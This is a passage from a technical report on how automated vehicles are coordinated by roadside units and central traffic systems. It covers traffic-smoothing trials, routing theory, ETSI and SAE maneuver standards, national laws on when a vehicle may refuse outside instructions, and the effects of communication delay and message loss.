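These episodes fit the theory but do not show how much fuel the system saved. Traffic differs from day to day, and the researchers did not switch the controllers on and off at random. Drivers may also have turned them off because traffic was already bad, which would produce the same pattern. Lee and colleagues give no overall saving or margin of error, and say only that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution".

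Other accounts of the project are more confident. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* project page states that the experiment demonstrated that automated vehicles can smooth the waves when they make up about 5% of traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), which covers one of the controllers in the same test, gives an expected share of only 1 to 3%. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by the Berkeley team, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. That figure does not cover the whole motorway, and without a margin of error the saving is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic.

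In simulations with 4% automated vehicles, the controllers chosen for the test cut fuel consumption by 17 to 23% in a stop-and-go wave, depending on the speed plan, and made almost no difference in free-flowing traffic. A controller tuned only for low speeds saved a similar amount of fuel in the wave but slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter, so the team combined it with a second controller for higher speeds.

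The road test cannot show whether the central planner was necessary, because it did not compare driving with and without the planner under the same traffic. Members of the team simulated a controller that used central traffic data, then trained another to imitate it using only the car's own sensors. Across ten scenarios, the first saved 16.6% of energy on average and the second 14.5%. If those figures carried over to real roads, most of the benefit would come from how each car drives, and the central data would add about two percentage points.

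### Central routing and altruistic vehicles

Routing takes place on a still longer timescale. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) examines mathematically whether central control helps, comparing two ways of routing automated vehicles among human drivers. In one, a central controller chooses routes for the whole automated fleet. In the other, each automated vehicle chooses its own route altruistically, trying to minimize everyone's total travel time. Human drivers minimize only their own travel time.

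Let f be the traffic on a road and t(f) the time it takes to drive along it. A human driver considers t(f). An altruistic vehicle considers

t(f) + f · t′(f)

where t′(f) is how much the travel time rises with each extra unit of traffic. The second term is the delay that the vehicle imposes on everyone else using the road.

Suppose two roads connect the same places. Road A always takes 20 minutes, while road B takes 10 + 10f minutes, where f is the share of all traffic using it. If every driver is selfish, they all take B, which then also takes 20 minutes. Now let 30% of vehicles be altruistic. The other 70%, driven by humans, still take B, which now takes 17 minutes. Another vehicle on B would delay the others by a total of 7 minutes, so it would add 24 minutes to total travel time, compared with 20 on A. The altruistic vehicles therefore choose A, and the average trip falls to 17.9 minutes.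 A central controller directing the same 30% would also send them all along A.

Yi and Wei proved that this agreement holds in general if travel times are convex, meaning that each additional vehicle slows a road by at least as much as the previous one did. Any equilibrium with altruistic vehicles is then also an equilibrium with a central controller, and vice versa. In such an equilibrium, no human driver can save time by switching routes, and neither the altruistic vehicles nor the controller can reduce total travel time while the human drivers' routes stay fixed.

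The reason is that convex travel times also make total travel time a convex function of the traffic on each road, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. If no single vehicle can reduce the total by switching, no group of vehicles switching together can reduce it either. Without convexity, the vehicles might settle on a pattern that only a large group switching together could improve.

The theorem simplifies traffic by assuming that each vehicle is a negligible part of a steady flow, that total demand is fixed, and that a road's travel time depends only on how many vehicles use it. Automated vehicles must also be fully altruistic and able to work out the delay they cause. In practice they would need network-wide traffic data to do this, probably from a central service. The result therefore removes a reason to make decisions centrally, but vehicles would still need central information.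 The theorem doesn't cover how quickly traffic reaches equilibrium, or what happens after an accident suddenly closes a road.

The order of decisions also matters. In Yi and Wei's model, the controller and the human drivers choose routes at the same time, and the controller treats the drivers' routes as given. A controller that committed to its routes first and anticipated how drivers would respond could do better.

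In one of Yi and Wei's examples, a small network with five possible routes, total travel time rose as the altruistic share grew from zero to about 5%. The altruistic vehicles took a long route to relieve congestion, but human drivers then changed their routes in ways that cancelled the benefit. A controller that could anticipate this could at least send its vehicles along the routes human drivers would have used, leaving total travel time no worse than before. With different travel times on one road, the same network improved overall as the altruistic share grew. Yi and Wei also proved that, under the travel-time formulas traffic planners commonly use, altruistic vehicles never make things worse where the only choice is between parallel roads, and that they have no effect if all routes take equally long when empty.

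### China's vehicle-road-cloud programme

China is trying to combine second-by-second support with traffic management for whole cities. In January 2024, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and four other ministries invited cities to apply for "vehicle-road-cloud integration" pilots running until 2026, and in July they selected 20 cities and groups of cities. The pilots include roadside sensors, cellular V2X radio links, in-vehicle terminals and a cloud platform for each city.

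The technical concept behind the programme divides the cloud by timescale. Edge servers near the road support individual vehicles, regional clouds manage traffic over larger areas, and a central cloud analyses data over longer periods. Vehicles can receive warnings, traffic-light timings and recommended speeds. The concept also covers joint decision-making and control, but a city can install the equipment and use it only for information and advice.

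The main argument against the programme is that on-board intelligence makes it unnecessary. A manufacturer that sells cars nationwide has to make them safe on roads without special equipment. Once a car can drive itself on those roads, roadside sensors add less, and the manufacturer has little reason to depend on equipment whose quality varies from city to city.

This argument is strong for steering and braking but weaker for decisions about whole roads. Better cameras on a car cannot detect a queue three kilometres ahead or the routes other vehicles are about to take. But getting that information does not necessarily require sensors at every intersection. The CIRCLES speed planner used commercial traffic data, reports from the cars and an ordinary mobile network, and the roadside cameras only measured the results. Navigation companies and manufacturers' cloud services could supply similar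 advice, so the case for a central traffic service does not by itself justify the cost of equipping the road.

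## When a vehicle may refuse: standards and law

Speed advice on motorways can still work if some vehicles refuse it, but when a roadside unit needs a gap in oncoming traffic, or the fire brigade needs an empty lane, one refusal can stop the maneuver. Standards bodies have therefore tried to define in advance which messages a vehicle may decline, and on what grounds. Lawmakers have concentrated on who is responsible for the driving when nobody is at the wheel.

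### Requests that need everyone's agreement

ETSI's 2024 technical report on maneuver coordination, TR 103 578, is preparatory work for a standard and is not binding. It describes two ways for a roadside unit or central system to cooperate with vehicles, either by seeking their agreement or by prescribing what they do.

When a roadside unit seeks agreement from vehicles, it recommends speeds, following distances or trajectories and sends the purpose of the maneuver so that the vehicles can judge whether to take part. Every vehicle with a role must accept before the maneuver starts. If one refuses, the roadside unit may propose something else.

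Each vehicle remains responsible for keeping its own trajectory safe and relies on its own view of the traffic, which limits what the roadside unit can usefully request. A vehicle can normally slow down safely whatever the others do, but if it drives closer to the vehicle in front, its safety depends on that vehicle behaving as agreed.

ETSI illustrates a central system with a "group start" at traffic lights, an idea from the industry association 5GAA. A traffic control centre groups waiting vehicles that will take the same path, and they all pull away when the light turns green. If each driver normally starts one second after the driver in front, the tenth car loses nine seconds, and a joint start could recover most of that time.

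A vehicle that cannot take part ends the group, and the vehicles behind it form a new one. In a long queue where 80% of vehicles are equipped and mix at random with the rest, groups would average five vehicles. At 50% they would average two, so there would be little to gain. Vehicles may also refuse to join. When ETSI published its study, nobody had tested the idea in an open environment.

A vehicle can reply to a proposal explicitly, with a message, or implicitly, through the behaviour or planned path in its regular status messages. In the French project PAC V2X, vehicles replied implicitly. They sent no explicit reply between receiving a proposal and carrying it out, so the roadside unit had to infer their agreement from their movements.

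Implicit replies save radio capacity but can arrive late. If a roadside unit asks a vehicle to start braking in four seconds, and the vehicle broadcasts only its current position and speed, the roadside unit cannot tell until then whether the vehicle has agreed. Including the planned path in the status message would reveal the decision earlier. ETSI also describes negotiations in which vehicles make counterproposals. These may find the best set of trajectories for several vehicles, but they take several rounds of messages.

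### A left turn across oncoming traffic

One of ETSI's examples shows how the design handles a refusal. A vehicle waiting to turn left at a busy four-way intersection has to give way to oncoming traffic, and a queue builds up behind it. A roadside unit sends an oncoming vehicle a request to slow down and open a gap.

If the oncoming vehicle gives up its right of way, the turning vehicle waits until its own sensors detect a large enough gap, then turns. If the oncoming vehicle refuses, the turning vehicle waits for another opportunity. The refusal delays the turning vehicle but creates no danger, because the turning vehicle never relied on the oncoming vehicle's agreement to yield.

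For the same reason, the simplest version works without a reply. The turning vehicle can even be an ordinary car without a radio, if a roadside camera detects its indicator. This version is looser than ETSI's general rule that everyone must accept first.

Relying only on a visible gap makes the maneuver less efficient. Suppose the turning vehicle needs six seconds to clear the intersection, and the oncoming vehicle is 70 metres away at 50 km/h, so it would arrive in 5.0 seconds. If the oncoming vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it slows to 36 km/h and arrives after 6.7 seconds, which is enough time if the turning vehicle sets off at once.

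If the turning vehicle waits until the braking is over, only 4.7 seconds remain, which is too short for it to turn. To leave six seconds at that point, the oncoming vehicle would have to slow to about 16 km/h. ETSI allows for an earlier start, in which the roadside unit tells the turning vehicle about the planned gap, but notes that this places much higher demands on everyone involved. The turning vehicle would be relying on a commitment as it crossed, and a late change to the plan could cause a collision.

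### Orders with exceptions

For the prescriptive form, ETSI suggests that standards could distinguish several levels of prescription and gives these examples.

| Level | Purpose of the instruction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intercepting or inspecting a vehicle | Mandatory |
| 1 | Safety | Mandatory |
| 2 | Emergency services | Mandatory |
| 3 | Road operator's work, for example in bad winter weather | Mandatory |
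| 4 | Traffic management over a wide area | Mandatory |
| 5 | Local traffic management | Mandatory or advisory, as the local traffic authority decides |
| 6 | Platooning, in which vehicles travel as a coordinated convoy | Mandatory |
| 7 | Priority for public transport | Mandatory |

The list is only a sketch, and ETSI sets no rule that a lower number outranks a higher one, though that order seems natural because it would put an ambulance ahead of a bus. Level 5 also covers much of what the designs in Braunschweig and Ulm-Lehr do, and whether their messages were binding would depend on the local authority.

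Senders need special permission from the relevant authority to issue such instructions. A police motorcycle might have permission to stop a car, for example, and a snowplough to clear a lane. ETSI's specification for roadside messages, updated in April 2026, uses a similar mechanism for the services it covers. The sender signs each message, and the sender's certificate lists what it may state and which privileges it may claim. A vehicle could therefore recognise that a message comes from a genuine roadside unit and still reject it because the unit has no authority to give that order.

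A vehicle may decline even a prescriptive message, but it must justify doing so. ETSI suggests that rules could also require it to record the reason for later inspection by a safety or traffic authority. Level 0 is stricter, and the vehicle should probably obey in every case, even if it only stops.

ETSI's one example of a valid reason is that the vehicle suspects the sender of misbehaviour. A pedestrian in the vehicle's path would presumably be another. The study does not list acceptable reasons, so it is unclear whether a vehicle could decline an order because of passenger discomfort or a manufacturer's unusually wide safety margin. A record would also need to include what the sensors detected, because an inspector could not otherwise tell a careful refusal from a faulty one.

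### Why "mandatory" still leaves the vehicle in charge

ETSI's example of a wrong-way driver shows how far a roadside unit's authority might extend. A camera detects a car entering a motorway by the exit ramp. The roadside unit orders the car to stop at the side of the road, then checks for equipped vehicles nearby and, if they are suitably positioned, orders them to stop too. Once it has verified that they have stopped, it tells the wrong-way car to reverse or make a U-turn, and then releases the others. If the car has no suitable radio or the other vehicles are badly placed, the unit alerts the road operator or police instead.

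All these instructions are prescriptive, but ETSI leaves their execution to the vehicles. Each vehicle must be able to analyse a message and reject it if it is implausible or inconsistent with other information. A roadside order is therefore mandatory in the same way as a red light (ETSI's own comparison), which a driver must obey but which does not operate the brakes.

The comparison works well for an order to stop, but less well when the roadside unit directs a car backwards down a ramp, because the car's planner must then evaluate a maneuver it would normally never choose. Strict checks will reject the order even though following it would rescue the car, while checks loose enough to allow the maneuver give less protection against a mistaken or forged order.

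Two of ETSI's cases give outside systems still more control. If a human is driving the wrong-way car, the roadside unit could switch it into automated mode before guiding it back. ETSI also describes a central supervisor that monitors driverless vehicles and can operate them remotely when they request help, when a dangerous situation develops or when the police want to intercept them. The supervisor can park the vehicle somewhere safe, then have it towed, give it a new destination or instruct it to follow another vehicle.

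In the ETSI study, a police vehicle that coordinates an interception is "fully responsible" for the coordination, while the other vehicles are responsible for their own maneuvers. The study does not settle how these responsibilities combine when both apply, as when the police vehicle orders a car to brake and another car runs into it. ETSI leaves open both the manufacturer's responsibilities after a fully automated vehicle is sold and the national and European rules for such emergencies.

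### Unfinished and competing standards

ETSI intends to turn this preparatory work into a technical specification, TS 103 561, which Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu still described as ongoing in January 2026. ETSI's April 2026 specification for roadside services covers messages for traffic-light phases, lane layouts, road-sign information and priority requests at traffic lights. It does not include maneuver coordination, although it allows for further message types. Manufacturers therefore have a much less settled basis for building products that follow a roadside unit's instructions, despite having a detailed account of how the unit might give them.

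The earlier American counterpart, SAE J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), defines how vehicles share and coordinate maneuvers with one another. Its first edition does not include roadside equipment as a sender, so it does not specify when a vehicle may refuse a request from a traffic management system.

J3186 also describes maneuvers differently from ETSI's study, which uses only trajectories. According to ETSI, J3186 divides each maneuver into parts and specifies which vehicle carries out each part, which vehicles it affects, and the road space and time it involves. The space can be a box at a fixed position, a box defined by the vehicles around it, or an area along a trajectory. A box between two moving vehicles suits a merge because it moves with the gap. SAE, which publishes J3186, and ETSI intend to work on harmonising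 their approaches.

SAE covers roadside orders separately in J3256, its information report on merges directed by infrastructure. The report combines these orders with messages in which the merging vehicles share their status or seek agreement among themselves. Its test procedure is meant for proof-of-concept trials in simulation and on test tracks.

China's industry standards have included a roadside coordination message since 2020. A vehicle can broadcast its intentions or ask for help in a separate message, and the roadside unit can respond by suggesting an action or path for that vehicle. The unit can also recommend a speed or behaviour for all vehicles in a lane. The roadside message identifies the kind of coordination, such as a merge or a reserved lane, but has no scale of obligation like ETSI's eight levels.

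China has since added a national standard for cooperative driving applications, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Application of cooperative intelligent transportation systems* (2024), which took effect on 1 March 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 44286.2, marks it as recommended, so following it is voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract requires it.

### Germany: a duty to check outside instructions

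Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. The Act divides a driver's duties among several parties. The keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, must maintain it and arrange for "technical supervision". The technical supervisor is a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers, but does not have to watch it continuously. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle meets the technical requirements and must protect its electronics and radio links against attack.

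If the vehicle injures someone, the keeper is liable even if not at fault, up to a legal limit. The keeper must also have insurance that covers the technical supervisor.

Section 1e of the Act requires the vehicle to be able to perform the driving task and obey the traffic rules without human intervention. If, for example, a broken-down lorry blocks its lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the vehicle must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", normally by stopping safely, and propose a way to continue. The supervisor then decides whether to approve it.

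The supervisor can also specify a maneuver. The vehicle must check it and, if it would endanger anyone, stop safely instead of carrying it out. German law thus obliges the vehicle to refuse a dangerous maneuver, while ETSI's study only allows a vehicle to decline if it gives a justification. The vehicle must also reach a minimal-risk state on its own if the radio link to the supervisor breaks.

The Act requires the keeper to store journey data in specified situations, such as accidents, near-accidents and interventions by the supervisor. These data include commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. An investigator could use them to work out why a vehicle disregarded an instruction, much as ETSI proposes.

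A technical supervisor acts for the vehicle's keeper and is not a traffic management system. These sections give a road authority's computer no comparable role. However, section 36 of Germany's general road traffic regulations requires road users to follow a police officer's signs and directions. These take precedence over all other rules but do not release road users from their duty of care. This is close to ETSI's idea of a mandatory message that is still subject to a safety check.

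Since December 2025, a separate German ordinance has allowed people to drive vehicles from a remote control station under a trial scheme. The remote driver counts as the vehicle's driver. German law thus lets someone outside the vehicle control its motion, as long as an identifiable human takes on the driver's role. When a roadside computer plans trajectories for passing cars, no person takes on that role for each car.

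### The United Kingdom: a company that answers for the driving

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. This will typically be the manufacturer or software developer. It must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, and regulators can impose penalties or withdraw the authorisation if it does not.

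Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person inside who may have to take over. While the vehicle drives itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey and respond to problems. Under an earlier Act from 2018, crash victims can claim first from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

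The 2024 Act is not yet fully in operation. The government plans to introduce the complete authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027, with permits for commercial pilots before then.

Under its definition, a vehicle travels autonomously if "equipment of the vehicle", and not an individual, controls it, and if no individual is monitoring it to intervene immediately. Recommendations and time windows fit this definition easily, because equipment in the vehicle still controls its motion. Trajectories from a roadside computer are a less clear case. A company could argue that the vehicle's controller remains in control because it checks and follows the path. A regulator could reply that the decisive equipment is beside the road and belongs to somebody else.

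The Act also lets ministers require traffic authorities in England to supply their traffic restrictions as digital data. This gives road authorities a formal role in automated driving, but one of supplying rules rather than directing individual maneuvers.

### The UN rules and European type approval

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which underlies these national laws, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with national law on its operation. The Convention defines such a system as "a vehicle system" that exercises dynamic control, which includes planning maneuvers and responding to traffic.

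Technical rules come from a UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways, with a driver who takes over on request. A broader regulation on automated driving systems has been in preparation for several years. The responsible UN working party agreed on a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a structured safety case and monitor their vehicles after sale. It too describes the automated driving system as vehicle hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task.

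Under these definitions, the vehicle has a complete driving system of its own, but that system may use outside information. A manufacturer could include roadside advice in its safety case, but would have to show that the vehicle remains safe when the advice is wrong or missing.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are more flexible for automated valet parking. They allow the system to use the car park's infrastructure, including its sensors, to perform the driving task.

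In November 2022, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for use by ordinary customers in a garage at Stuttgart Airport. Bosch's sensors in the building monitor the route and guide the car, and the car carries out the commands. The approval shows that an authority can accept infrastructure as part of the driving system, although a garage has slow traffic, a fixed layout and a single operator.

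### California's orders to driverless fleets

California requires driverless fleets to leave or avoid an area when an emergency official orders it. Under Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and in operation since July 2026, the official can send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" that marks the area on a map, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. The state's rules also require a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, with calls answered within 30 seconds.

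The order goes to the company, not directly to the cars. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so the order cannot prevent a collision or clear a lane for an ambulance that is already close. It is a routing decision, like those made for whole roads and networks. The official decides which areas the vehicles must avoid, and each vehicle's planner works out how to leave them.

This division avoids most of the difficulty with refusals. A car boxed in behind a fire engine does not need to reject the order, because it can comply once it has room to move. The manufacturer must direct its fleet by the deadline, but some cars may take longer to get out.

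The same law also lets a police officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to fine. The manufacturer receives both the orders and the notices, which gives it a clear incentive to keep control of how its cars respond.

### Does the law force the decision into the vehicle?

Koopmann and colleagues cited the legal situation as one reason for leaving safety-critical decisions to the vehicle. They wrote in 2020, when German law still required a driver who could take over. The laws passed since then support part of their claim.

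Standards and law most strongly support the vehicle's power to override outside instructions. A driverless vehicle in Germany must be able to stop safely without outside help and must reject a supervisor's maneuver if it is dangerous. A design that had the vehicle follow a roadside trajectory unchecked would be very hard to reconcile with those requirements on a public road. The UK and UN definitions also favor this power, since both are based on a system that is part of the vehicle.

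The law does not reserve the other powers for the vehicle to the same extent. None of these rules prevents a traffic management system from proposing a maneuver or allocating a time window, or a vehicle from automatically accepting every safe proposal. Traffic lights already determine who crosses first, and drivers may not refuse a red light just because waiting is inconvenient.

This matters most for the payoff matrix, which lets a vehicle decline a safe lane change to save its passengers time. That freedom comes from the manufacturer's interests and the ordinary rules on right of way. A law could require vehicles to give way when a roadside unit instructs them to, as long as they could still refuse on safety grounds. The resulting system would resemble the time windows at Ulm-Lehr more than a negotiation.

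Managed automated driving is closer to the legal boundary. The onboard checks and fallback trajectories at Tostmannplatz fit the German requirements in principle. But safety drivers were on board, so the trial did not settle who would be responsible for a driverless car following a trajectory sent from the roadside. This is hardly an issue in marshalling, where one operator can be responsible for a whole closed site.

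Manufacturers also have a financial reason to keep more control than the law requires. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for defects in a digital service that its product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer provided the service or agreed to its integration. The Directive's examples include the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system.

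A carmaker that lets a city's roadside computer plan trajectories for its cars could have to pay for that computer's mistakes. It might recover the money from the city, but only if it could prove where the error arose. Checking the trajectories in the vehicle reduces the risk of a crash, and logging each refusal helps the carmaker defend itself. Legislators could weaken the carmaker's incentive to add these checks and logs by making the roadside operator directly liable for the trajectories it sends.

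## Delay, lost messages and failure of the central system

Even a correct instruction can be dangerous if it arrives late, and a vehicle that relies on outside guidance must cope when that guidance stops. Delay therefore helps determine which decisions a traffic management system can take over.

### From measurement to action

End-to-end delay is the time from a sensor measurement to the vehicle action based on it. ETSI divides most of it into six steps. When a roadside unit asks a car to slow down, they are:

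1. The roadside computer turns its sensor data into a list of road users.
2. It decides what to ask of the car.
3. Its communication software prepares and secures the message.
4. The message crosses the network.
5. The car's communication software checks and unpacks it.
6. The car decides how to respond.

ETSI's sum starts when the sensor data become available and ends with the car's decision, so it leaves out the time the sensor takes to measure and the time the brakes take to respond, which was about 100 milliseconds in Yu and colleagues' campus trial.

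Over a direct radio link, the fourth step takes only a few milliseconds. A central system without sensors at the site first has to collect data from vehicles and roadside units and then send its decision back. ETSI adds the delays of these two transfers together for every new maneuver. The table shows the effect with illustrative figures, assuming that a message takes 5 milliseconds over a fast local network or 50 milliseconds over a mobile network and the internet, plus 5 milliseconds for the communication software at each end.

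| Step | Roadside computer with its own sensors | Centre in the cloud | Centre at the network edge or on fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing sensor data | 30 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Sending data to the centre | None | 60 ms | 15 ms |
| Deciding | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Sending the decision | 15 ms | 60 ms | 15 ms |
| Response by the in-vehicle planner | 20 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Total | 105 ms | 210 ms | 120 ms |

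The last column covers two arrangements that ETSI describes. An operator can run the central software in the mobile network's base stations (the network edge), which cuts the network delay to a few milliseconds with 5G. Every base station along the vehicles' routes then needs the software. Alternatively, a road operator can connect its roadside units to its own traffic centre by optical fibre, which is similarly fast but requires fibre along the road.

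### How much delay each decision tolerates

A vehicle travelling at speed v covers a distance of v × τ during a delay τ.

| Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 16.7 m |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 33.3 m |

These distances matter most in an emergency. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and the car brakes 100 milliseconds late, it hits the pedestrian at 17 km/h. If it brakes 500 milliseconds late, the impact speed is 38 km/h. The vehicle should therefore make emergency braking decisions itself wherever its own sensors can detect the hazard. A roadside warning is still useful when they can't, because braking late can still reduce the impact speed.

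Delay does less harm when a computer can predict what happens in the meantime. If a position report includes the time of measurement, the receiver can calculate how far the vehicle has moved since. The remaining error comes from changes in speed. For an unexpected acceleration or braking a, it is

e = ½ a τ²

With braking at 4 m/s², the error is 2 centimetres after 100 milliseconds, 50 centimetres after 500 and 2 metres after a second. A roadside computer that plans trajectories can therefore tolerate a few hundred milliseconds of delay in tracking traffic it has already detected, as long as the vehicle reacts to new hazards itself. If the roadside computer must also handle new hazards, it has to plan as quickly as emergency braking requires.

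Time windows tolerate more delay because they lie several seconds ahead. The car in the earlier example was 70 metres from a conflict zone, travelling at 50 km/h, with a window opening after 6 seconds. If the message arrives half a second late, the car has to average 41 km/h over the remaining distance instead of 42 km/h over the whole distance, which makes almost no difference. If it arrives three seconds late, the car has to brake at 3 m/s² all the way to the zone, which is uncomfortable, and a longer delay can make the window impossible to meet. Speed advice for a motorway can tolerate delays of minutes, as in the Nashville test, which used traffic data about three minutes old.

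One slow message can cause a collision, so average delay isn't enough to judge any of these decisions. ETSI therefore makes the remote actions that a central supervisor may propose depend on the supervisor's technical performance, including its worst-case delay.

### Crossroads: commands with a future start time

Variable delay makes it uncertain where a car approaching an intersection will change speed. Suppose a car requests a crossing when it is 70 metres away, and the intersection manager replies with a new speed that the car adopts at once. The car changes speed 69.7 metres from the intersection if the reply takes 20 milliseconds, but 67.9 metres away if it takes 150 milliseconds. Because the delay is unpredictable, the manager has to keep extra space clear around the car.

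Andert, Khayatian and Shrivastava (2017), in *Crossroads*, remove this uncertainty by adding a start time to the command. The car's request includes its position, its speed and the time of sending, T_T. The manager adds the worst-case delay to obtain the start time T_E, and replies with T_E and an arrival time. The car keeps its old speed until T_E, even if the reply arrives early. Its distance from the intersection at that moment is

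D_E = D_T − v (T_E − T_T)

where D_T is its distance when it sent the request and v is its speed. With a worst-case delay of 150 milliseconds, the car in the example always changes speed at 67.9 metres.

Andert and colleagues measured the necessary buffers with eight radio-controlled cars at one-tenth scale, which had a top speed of 3 m/s. Control and sensing errors required 75 millimetres in front of and behind each car, and clock differences required another 3 millimetres. In the worst case, when four cars arrived at once, the manager took 135 milliseconds to compute its replies and the radio added 15 milliseconds. A car at top speed covers 45 centimetres in that time, so the delay required a further buffer of that length at each end. A car 57 centimetres long would occupy 1.62 metres of road with the delay buffer and 72 centimetres without it.

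They then ran ten traffic scenarios on the model intersection. Average waiting time was 24% longer with the delay buffer than with Crossroads when all the cars arrived almost together, and 8% longer in sparse traffic. In computer simulations, average throughput with Crossroads was 36% higher than with the delay buffer and 15% higher than with AIM, Dresner and Stone's reservation system, according to the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives these averages as 62% and 36%. Throughput here means the number of vehicles divided by their total waiting time, so the percentages are not increases in vehicles per hour.

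AIM needs no delay buffer either, because the manager's approval does not change the arrival time and speed that the vehicle proposed. However, vehicles send repeated requests after refusals, so AIM needed up to 16 times as much computation as Crossroads in the simulations.

In a follow-up, Crossroads+, Khayatian and colleagues used simulation to extend the method to intersections with several lanes. They reported 15% less uncertainty about vehicles' positions than with conventional techniques and up to 36% better throughput.

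The method depends on synchronized clocks and a reliable upper limit for the delay. If no reply arrives in time, the car slows down, prepares to stop and sends a new request. A longer limit makes late replies rarer but postpones every change of speed. With a limit of one second, a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres before it could act on a reply that may have taken only 50 milliseconds. Setting a future start time also does not help with hazards that appear after the manager has made its plan.

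### Crowded channels and lost messages

In the road tests at Ulm-Lehr and Tostmannplatz, communication took well under a tenth of a second. Negotiation is slower. In Heß and colleagues' trial, a reply took about half a second.

*Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025), from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, describes a more recent test-track trial. A central algorithm coordinated the crossing, using messages that also contained the trajectories of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. Vehicles crossed faster than without cooperation, but negotiation took extra time in complicated situations involving vulnerable road users.

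The evidence on crowding comes from simulation, because a few test vehicles cannot show what happens when hundreds share a radio channel. When too many vehicles transmit, their messages collide and receivers lose them. European radios limit this with congestion control, in which each radio measures how much of the time the channel is busy and sends fewer messages as that share rises. The reactive version lowers the permitted rate in steps, while the adaptive version adjusts it gradually towards a target of 68% busy time.

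Congestion control can slow coordination, because it may discard a request or a reply. In a simulation of a six-lane highway, every vehicle sent its planned trajectory ten times a second, and vehicles always accepted requests to make room for a lane change. With 10 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, a request and its acceptance took about 100 milliseconds. With 40 vehicles, the time rose by 20% without congestion control, by 54% with the adaptive version and by 172% with the reactive version, which took about 270 milliseconds. At 120 km/h, a vehicle travels 9 metres in 270 milliseconds.

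Sending routine updates less often worked better. In another version of the simulation, vehicles sent a new trajectory only when their plan had changed by more than 1.5 metres or a second had passed, and returned to ten messages a second while negotiating. At the highest density, this cut the share of time the channel was busy from 67% to 12%, and negotiation time stopped increasing with traffic. However, vehicles had older information about neighbours whose plans had changed only slightly. A similar trade-off applies to a roadside unit that broadcasts trajectories on the same channel.

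Repeating a request protects against individual losses. If each message independently has a 50% chance of being lost, ten in a row will all be lost only about once in a thousand attempts. But losses are often not independent, since a lorry that blocks one message may block the next nine.

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues found repetition very effective in their highway simulations (*Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*). The table shows how the vehicles' attempts to negotiate lane changes ended.

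| Outcome (simulated) | 10 vehicles per km per lane | 25 vehicles per km per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed lane change completed | 62.3% | 27.0% |
| Partner already busy with another maneuver | 9.2% | 24.9% |
| Agreement reached, but planned lane change not carried out | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| Negotiation failed because of lost messages | 0.05% | 0.08% |

Most failures happened because traffic developed differently from the plan. The share of failures attributed to busy partners is somewhat inflated, because a vehicle could keep asking the same busy neighbour. Still, in these conditions a perfect radio link would have saved fewer than one attempt in a thousand, while better prediction of the surrounding traffic could have saved many more.

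### When guidance stops halfway through a maneuver

A lost message can leave two vehicles with different records of what they agreed. In Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' protocol, the vehicle that has offered to make room cancels the maneuver if no confirmation arrives before the one-second negotiation limit. The requesting vehicle may already have received the acceptance and be waiting for the gap. It stops waiting when the other vehicle's next routine message shows the cancellation, or otherwise three seconds after the planned end of the maneuver. This delays the requesting vehicle but is not dangerous if it checks the gap with its own sensors before moving over.

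Vehicles also change the identity in their radio messages from time to time, which makes them harder to track. If a vehicle does this during a maneuver, its partner may no longer recognise it. ETSI suggests a signal that keeps identities unchanged for a limited period.

The effect of a central system failure depends on how much of the plan the vehicle already has. A car that has received a time window can still use it after the link fails, because it can drive to the conflict zone and check that the zone is clear without further messages. If the car instead follows a stream of roadside trajectories, it has guidance only until the last one ends, and then needs a fallback trajectory or its own planner.

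Failure of a single link can be harder to handle than failure of the whole system. If the roadside computer stops, all the vehicles have plans from the same moment, which remain compatible for a few seconds. If only one vehicle loses contact, the computer may send the others new plans that depend on the disconnected vehicle also changing course. To prevent this, vehicles can acknowledge each plan, and the computer can treat any vehicle that stops responding like one with a human driver, as Hybrid AIM does after a lost request.

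A vehicle that loses guidance while it can still stop before the conflict zone can fall back on the ordinary priority rules. If it is too close to stop, its planner usually has to drive it through and out of the zone.

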